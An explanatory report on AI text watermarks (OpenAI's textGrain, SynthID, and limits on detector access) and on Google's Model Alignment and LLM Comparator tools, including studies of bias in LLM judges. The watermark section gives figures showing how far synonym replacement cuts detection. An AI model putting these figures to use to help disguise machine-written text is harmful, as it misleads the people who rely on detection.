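OpenAI announced its own text watermark, textGrain, on 5 October 2026, although it was already using Google's SynthID to mark images and audio. According to *OpenAI text watermark detection drops to 17% after 25% of words change* (Rijo, 2026), OpenAI said textGrain "matched or exceeded" the other methods it tested, including SynthID for text, but published no figures for the comparison.

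*textGrain watermarking is harder to detect* (2026) describes the method as a combination of two older ones. Like Gumbel sampling, it preserves the model's probabilities on average. Like Soft Red List, it leaves some of the choice to ordinary chance, which makes the model less repetitive. OpenAI uses an "entropy budget" to balance variety against watermark strength. The extra variety makes the watermark harder to detect, as the paper's title indicates.

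OpenAI published detection rates for textGrain at a target false-positive rate of 1 percent. The table combines figures from Rijo's article with those from *AI가 쓴 글 식별한다* (정, 2026), an article for the Korean news site iNews24.

| Text | Words replaced with synonyms | Watermarks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Psychology, 200 tokens | None | About 80% |
| Psychology, 400 tokens | None | About 95% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | None | 92% |
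| Editing test, 400 tokens | 10% | 66% |
| Editing test, 400 tokens | 25% | 17% |

OpenAI said detection was "substantially lower" for mathematics and other subjects with less freedom in wording. The published results for edited text are for 400 tokens, and detection would presumably be worse for shorter passages after the same changes.

These rates don't apply to SynthID Text, which may hold up better or worse. It has a similar weakness, though, because each g-value usually depends on five tokens. If someone replaces a random 10 percent of the tokens, about 59 percent of the g-values still depend on five original tokens. If they replace 25 percent, only about 24 percent do.

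OpenAI also introduced its watermark more cautiously than Anthropic. Over the following weeks, it planned to roll out the watermark for eligible text from ChatGPT and Codex, its coding tool, at first only in the European Union. Developers who use its models through the paid service can turn on the watermark anywhere in the world, but it is off by default. OpenAI said that starting in one region would let it learn from users' feedback.

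### Who can check a text

In late 2026, few people could test text for a watermark. Anthropic promised in August that it would soon offer a detection service, which was in private preview by early December. Regulators, law enforcement, media, fact-checkers, independent researchers, educational organisations and civil society groups in the EU could apply, along with selected businesses that need to check their own Claude text to comply with the law.

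OpenAI limited its detector to researchers and expert organisations, which it approved case by case. The detector reports only whether it finds an OpenAI watermark and doesn't reveal the user or the conversation. Google still offered no public way to check text.

All three companies let the public check some other kinds of content. OpenAI has a public tool for images and audio, and Anthropic has one that reads the signed label attached to files made with Claude. OpenAI said it was keeping the text detector off the public web because of "the risk of missed watermarks and false positives". This concern is fair because people can badly misread a 1 percent error rate. A public detector would also help anyone trying to evade the watermark.

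However, the restrictions put some people at a disadvantage. A university may qualify to use Anthropic's detector, but students aren't listed as eligible users, so a student it accuses may be unable to repeat the test. Readers also have to trust the results of reporters, who can apply for access.

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist formerly at OpenAI, proposed the approach behind this family of watermarks in 2022. On 2 December 2026, the day the transition period ended, Byrne reported in EUobserver that Aaronson was "gratified" to see the EU AI Act pass but "disappointed" that the public had no effective detection tools (*Despite the EU AI Act's watermarking rule, AI firms struggle to recognise their own creations*, 2026).

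Even with public detectors, someone with a text of unknown origin would have to try each company's detector, because Anthropic and Google use different keys for versions of the same method, and OpenAI uses a different method.

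## Model Alignment and LLM Comparator: using language models to revise prompts and compare answers

Developers can use Model Alignment to rewrite their prompts and LLM Comparator to check whether a change improved a model's answers. A language model does much of the rewriting and judging, which makes the tools quick and cheap to use but also means their results depend on how well that model performs these tasks.

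### How Model Alignment revises a prompt

Model Alignment changes the prompt and not the model's weights, so a developer can try a revision without training anything and return to the old prompt if the new one is worse. But the model may fail to follow the instructions in the prompt.

Google describes two ways to turn a developer's feedback on an answer into a new prompt. In the guideline route, a language model first turns the feedback into a general rule, then rewrites the prompt to follow all the rules collected so far. Developers can also add their own rules. In the direct route, the model writes the new prompt directly from the old prompt, the answer and the feedback.

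PAIR explains that the direct route needs one model call for each piece of feedback instead of two. However, only the guideline route produces a list of rules, which developers can reuse in other prompts and which can help colleagues understand what a prompt is for. A company that has to show how it enforces a content policy would probably want the list. The library's first version offered only the guideline route.

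In the guideline route, the developer can give feedback as criticism, praise or their own rewrite of the answer. The feedback may add a rule, change a related one or delete one it contradicts. The library can also suggest criticisms and praise for the developer to choose from. One model can run the prompt while another rewrites it. Google's demonstration uses Gemini to improve prompts for Gemma 2.

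Google also built a version of the direct route, called "refine prompt", into Vertex AI Studio, its web-based workspace for developing with language models. Gemini drafts a revision, and the developer can accept it or change the feedback and ask for another.

Here is an invented example, in which an online garden shop builds an assistant for its customers:

| Stage | Text |
|---|---|
| Content policy | Answers must explain how to use garden chemicals safely around food. |
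| First prompt | Answer this gardening question in a friendly tone: {question} |
| Bad answer to a question about aphids on tomatoes | Spray the plants with insecticide every week until the aphids are gone. |
| Critique | The answer recommends insecticide on a food plant but doesn't mention how long to wait before picking. |
| Guideline | When recommending a pesticide for a food plant, tell the customer to check the label for the waiting time before harvest. |
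| Revised prompt | Answer this gardening question in a friendly tone. If you recommend a pesticide for a food plant, tell the customer to check the label for the waiting time before harvest: {question} |

The direct route would revise the prompt from the critique, without a guideline. Either way, the new prompt is narrower than the policy because the critique concerned only one answer. A customer who asks about using weedkiller beside a vegetable bed might still get unsafe advice. The developer could prevent this by adding the policy to the guidelines.

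PAIR's own example has a similar gap. A prompt asks for three uses for scissors, and the model suggests cutting paper, cloth and hair. In response to the criticism that none of these is creative, the library adds a rule to include at least one creative use. The model then replaces cutting hair with making paper snowflakes, which satisfies the rule but leaves two ordinary suggestions.

### The research behind the library

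The guideline route comes from a chatbot-building tool presented in *ConstitutionMaker* (Petridis, Donsbach and colleagues, 2023). The tool's idea of written principles comes from Constitutional AI, in which a model rewrites answers that break a set of principles and then trains on the rewrites. ConstitutionMaker puts the principles in the prompt instead.

The researchers first watched eight professionals write principles by hand. People often disliked an answer but struggled both to explain why and to turn the explanation into a principle. ConstitutionMaker therefore shows three possible answers at each step of a conversation. The user can praise, criticise or rewrite any of them, and a language model turns this feedback into a principle.

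Fourteen professionals from a large technology company then tested the tool. Each spent 20 minutes writing principles for one chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 20 minutes on another with a simpler version. The simpler version showed one answer at a time and left them to write the principles themselves. The chatbots were a holiday planner and a meal planner. The researchers varied the order of the tools and which chatbot went with each.

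Twelve of the 14 participants preferred ConstitutionMaker to the simpler version. Participants wrote an average of 6.78 principles per chatbot with ConstitutionMaker and 4.42 without it. On a seven-point scale, they rated its principles 5.79 for guiding the chatbot effectively, compared with 4.0 for the simpler version, and rated the mental effort 3.0, compared with 5.21. Their ratings of how varied their principles were did not differ significantly.

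This is reasonable evidence that the tool makes principles easier to write. It is much weaker evidence that the chatbots improved, because the researchers relied on participants' impressions and had no one else rate the answers. The simpler version lacked both the extra answers and the help with writing principles, so the study can't separate their effects. This matters for Model Alignment because its documented workflow returns one answer at a time. Participants wrote 40 of their 95 ConstitutionMaker principles by praising an answer, usually after comparing the three answers and picking their favourite.

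The study also found problems with the principles themselves. One participant praised the holiday chatbot for asking about his budget, and the tool produced a principle to ask about budget before suggesting destinations. The chatbot then asked only about budget, although it had asked about other things before. Another participant, using the simpler version, wrote one principle requiring at least ten recommendations and a second requiring exactly one, and the chatbot alternated between them.

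Model Alignment can now delete a rule that new feedback contradicts. This would stop the alternation, but the developer might still want the deleted rule in other situations. That participant wanted a long list of hotels at one point and a single choice at another, so stating when each rule applies would be a better fix. Petridis and colleagues also warn that a model may stop applying older principles as the list grows.

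The library includes a third method for developers who have labelled examples, such as comments that people have marked as offensive or harmless. A model examines the mistakes made with the current prompt, edits the prompt's principles and keeps the versions that classify the examples best. In *ConstitutionalExperts*, Petridis, Wedin and colleagues (2024) tested this approach on six datasets and report that it beat other automatic ways of improving prompts by 10.9 percent on F1, a score that penalises both missed cases and false alarms. The tests used classification tasks with known right answers, so the result doesn't show that the library improves open-ended replies.

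Google's and PAIR's documentation includes no evaluation of the Model Alignment library itself. The evidence for it comes from these two research projects. The direct route, which Google chose for Vertex AI Studio, has the least support because ConstitutionMaker always created a principle first.

### How LLM Comparator scores two answers

LLM Comparator helps developers interpret side-by-side evaluations, which usually compare a new model with an older one on hundreds or thousands of prompts. Reading that many pairs of answers takes people a long time, so developers often use an LLM judge to compare them. The judge receives the prompt and both answers, explains which answer is better, and then chooses a rating.

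*LLM Comparator* (Kahng, Tenney and colleagues, 2024), the main paper on the tool, describes a seven-point scale that runs in steps of 0.5 from 1.5 ("A is much better") through 0 (a tie) to −1.5 ("B is much better"). In the paper's example, the judge rates every pair six times, with the order of the answers reversed in half of the ratings, and the software averages the scores. Model A wins if the average is above 0.25, B wins if it is below −0.25, and anything in between is a tie.

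Reversing the order cancels a consistent preference for the first or second answer. If a judge always rates the first answer slightly better, Model A gets 0.5 three times and −0.5 three times, for an average of 0, which is a tie. If the judge instead always rates the longer answer slightly better, that answer gets all six votes in either order and wins with an average of 0.5.

The tool then shows the results in three ways, which Kahng and colleagues call "when", "why" and "how". The first is a chart of scores and win rates for each category of prompt, such as coding or email writing, with 95 percent confidence intervals. The chart highlights categories where the difference is statistically significant, but some highlights may be due to chance if developers look at many categories. With ten independent categories and no real difference between the models, there would be about a 40 percent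 chance that at least one looks significant at that level.

To show why one model won, a language model condenses the judge's explanations into short points and proposes labels for common themes, such as "is more concise". The software matches points to labels by similarity of meaning and counts how often each theme came up in favour of each model. A point can match several labels or none.

Kahng and colleagues tested this grouping on ten pairs of models. They used another language model to decide which points belonged under each label, after finding that it agreed with human judgement on 91 percent of a small sample. On a scale where 1 is perfect overlap, their method scored 0.63, compared with 0.43 for the better of two standard grouping methods. But the labels covered only about 43 percent of the points, and the standard methods did no better on this measure. A developer who reads only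 the grouped reasons may miss more than half of what the judge wrote. The explanations may also leave out whatever influenced the judge's rating.

The "how" part analyzes the answers directly, so it depends less on the judge. It lists phrases that one model uses much more often than the other, and developers can write small functions that count words or find features such as bulleted lists. In Google's example, Gemma 1.1 beat Gemma 1.0 in most categories, and the judge mainly cited the amount of detail. The tool also showed that Gemma 1.1 used more bulleted lists and never began an answer with "Sure", which Gemma 1.0 often did.

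### What users did with LLM Comparator

The researchers observed six Google employees for about 45 minutes each as they used the tool on evaluations they had recently run. Two participants began by reading individual answers closely. Three searched for known problems, such as needless apologies, and some used the grouped reasons to decide what to read. One hid the scores and tried to predict them. Another said checking examples was essential because the judge is not always right, as an earlier paper by the same team reports.

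A survey of 26 repeat users at Google produced similar results. Eighteen said they often or always read individual prompts and answers, and 22 were satisfied with how the tool supports this. Only 12 were satisfied with its pattern search. Of the 24 who answered a question about confidently telling two models apart, 20 found the tool helpful for this. Because the respondents had chosen to keep using the tool, they were probably more satisfied than users overall.

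More than 400 people at Google used LLM Comparator in its first three months, and more than 1,000 in its first five. By then it had supported the analysis of over 2,500 evaluations. Just over 280 people had analysed at least three, and more than 100 had opened ten or more, so most users had tried it only once or twice. These are good numbers for an internal research tool, but neither study measured whether people reached correct conclusions with it.

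### Biases in LLM judges

Much of the later research on LLM judges applies directly to LLM Comparator's results. *Judging the Judges* (Soumik, 2026) tested five models, including two versions of Gemini, on pairs of answers with essentially the same content, which a fair judge should call a tie. One set paired normal answers with padded versions about 2.8 times as long. Another paired plain prose with text formatted in Markdown, with features such as headings and bulleted lists.

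Each score below is the share of pairs in which the judge chose the longer or formatted answer, minus the share in which it chose the other one. A score of 0 means no overall preference.

| Judge | Preference for the longer answer | Preference for Markdown |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 | +0.76 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 | +0.72 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | +0.44 | +0.40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 | +0.68 |
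| GPT-4o | −0.04 | +0.10 |

Formatting mattered most. Four of the five models chose Markdown in 73 to 97 percent of 30 pairs, while two people who judged the same pairs preferred it only 57 percent of the time on average, which suggests that easier reading may not fully explain the models' preference. The human sample is small, and all five models date from 2024 or 2025, so newer judges may behave differently. Still, the result casts some doubt on Google's Gemma example, because LLM Comparator's library uses a Gemini model as its default judge and the winning model in that example used more bulleted lists.

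Soumik found almost no position bias, at most 0.04 on the same kind of scale. Reversing the order can still be useful, because his test used identical answers and an average can hide preferences that point in different directions on different questions. *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) examines four judges on harder questions with known correct verdicts. The judges were right on 60 to 69 percent of pairs when reversing the order didn't change their choice, but on 47 to 51 percent, about chance, when it did. LLM Comparator's averaging handles changed verdicts well because opposite verdicts tend to cancel out and produce a tie.

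Repeating the ratings also helps with random variation. In *Pinned and Still Unstable* (2026), Gemini 2.5 Pro judged the same pairs of answers ten times in the same order. It gave the same verdict every time on 76 to 82 percent of the prompts, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so on 92.5 percent. Six ratings reduce this variation but can't remove a bias that affects every rating.

Researchers disagree more about whether judges favour their own answers. Of the 20 models covered in *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), eight favoured their own answers, nine rated them too low and three were close to neutral. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that every judge in a medical test ranked its own answer higher than outside judges did. Hiding the models' names removed only about 8 percent of the effect, so the judges were probably responding to something in the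 answers themselves.

A judge often chooses the wrong answer when a question is difficult for it. If that answer happens to be its own, the mistake looks like self-preference, which explains some of the earlier evidence. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) corrects for this by checking how the judge behaves on similar pairs that don't include its own answer. In a re-examination of four influential papers, the judges' uncertainty on difficult questions explained an average of 89.6 percent of the measured self-preference. Some bias remained, but its size and even its direction seem to depend on the model and the task, so a developer can't assume that a particular judge is fair or unfair to its own answers.

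Detailed scoring instructions help with some of these problems. Soumik combined a reversed order with a list of criteria and a request for step-by-step reasoning. This raised Gemini 2.5 Flash's agreement with human preferences by 7.5 percentage points to 71 percent, the highest of any combination he tested. Developers could use the same criteria in LLM Comparator, which lets them write their own judge prompt. This probably won't remove self-preference, which persisted even with detailed criteria in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026).

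LLM Comparator makes differences in length and formatting easy to check, but it doesn't correct for them. If the winning model's answers are much longer, developers can compare pairs of similar length or read some of the longer answers to see whether the extra text is useful. They can also replace the default judge with a model from another company, which *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (2026) recommends as a precaution against self-preference.

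Model Alignment has fewer built-in checks. A person usually supplies the feedback and can read the new prompt before using it, which should catch obvious mistakes. But the library doesn't test whether the revision made other answers worse, and a developer who accepts its suggested criticisms is relying on the model's output to define what counts as a problem. The studies above tested models as judges, so they don't measure how often a model's own preferences affect the prompts it rewrites.

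### Using the two tools in sequence

LLM Comparator can fill part of this gap because, as Google notes, it can compare two prompts for the same model. The garden shop from the earlier example could run its old and revised prompts on several hundred customer questions that it had not used when writing the revision. Some questions should be about pesticides and others about unrelated subjects such as pruning or delivery times.

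The results by category would show whether the pesticide answers improved and whether those in any other category got worse. The developer could then search the answers for "label" to see how often the new instruction took effect. If the assistant now told customers to check the label before spraying soapy water, the rule would be too broad, and the developer could return to Model Alignment with that criticism.

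If Gemini both rewrites the prompt and judges the answers, the new prompt may produce the kind of answer that Gemini rates highly, so a different judge would be better. The comparison also measures only which prompt's answers are better. The judge could prefer the revised prompt's answers nearly every time even if one in twenty gave dangerous advice. To find out whether the assistant follows the policy, the shop has to count violations separately, ideally with people checking at least a sample. LLM Comparator can display these human ratings next to the judge's scores.

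### Uptake and maintenance

There is little public evidence of how many developers outside Google use either tool. LLM Comparator's page on the code-sharing site GitHub had 416 stars in spring 2025, according to Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, and 521 by March 2026. Stars work like bookmarks, so they show interest rather than regular use. The last code change that Ecosyste.ms recorded was on 11 February 2025, and the project's owner archived the project on 12 February 2026.

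Even less is known about Model Alignment. In April 2026, its GitHub page showed only four commits, but no notice that the project had ended. Google may do most of the development internally and publish only finished versions. More people have probably used the "refine prompt" button in Vertex AI Studio than the library, since the button requires no programming, but Google's documentation gives no usage figures for it.

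The LLM Comparator library's default settings and Model Alignment's sample code specify Gemini models from around the time the tools were released, so anyone starting now will probably have to choose newer ones.
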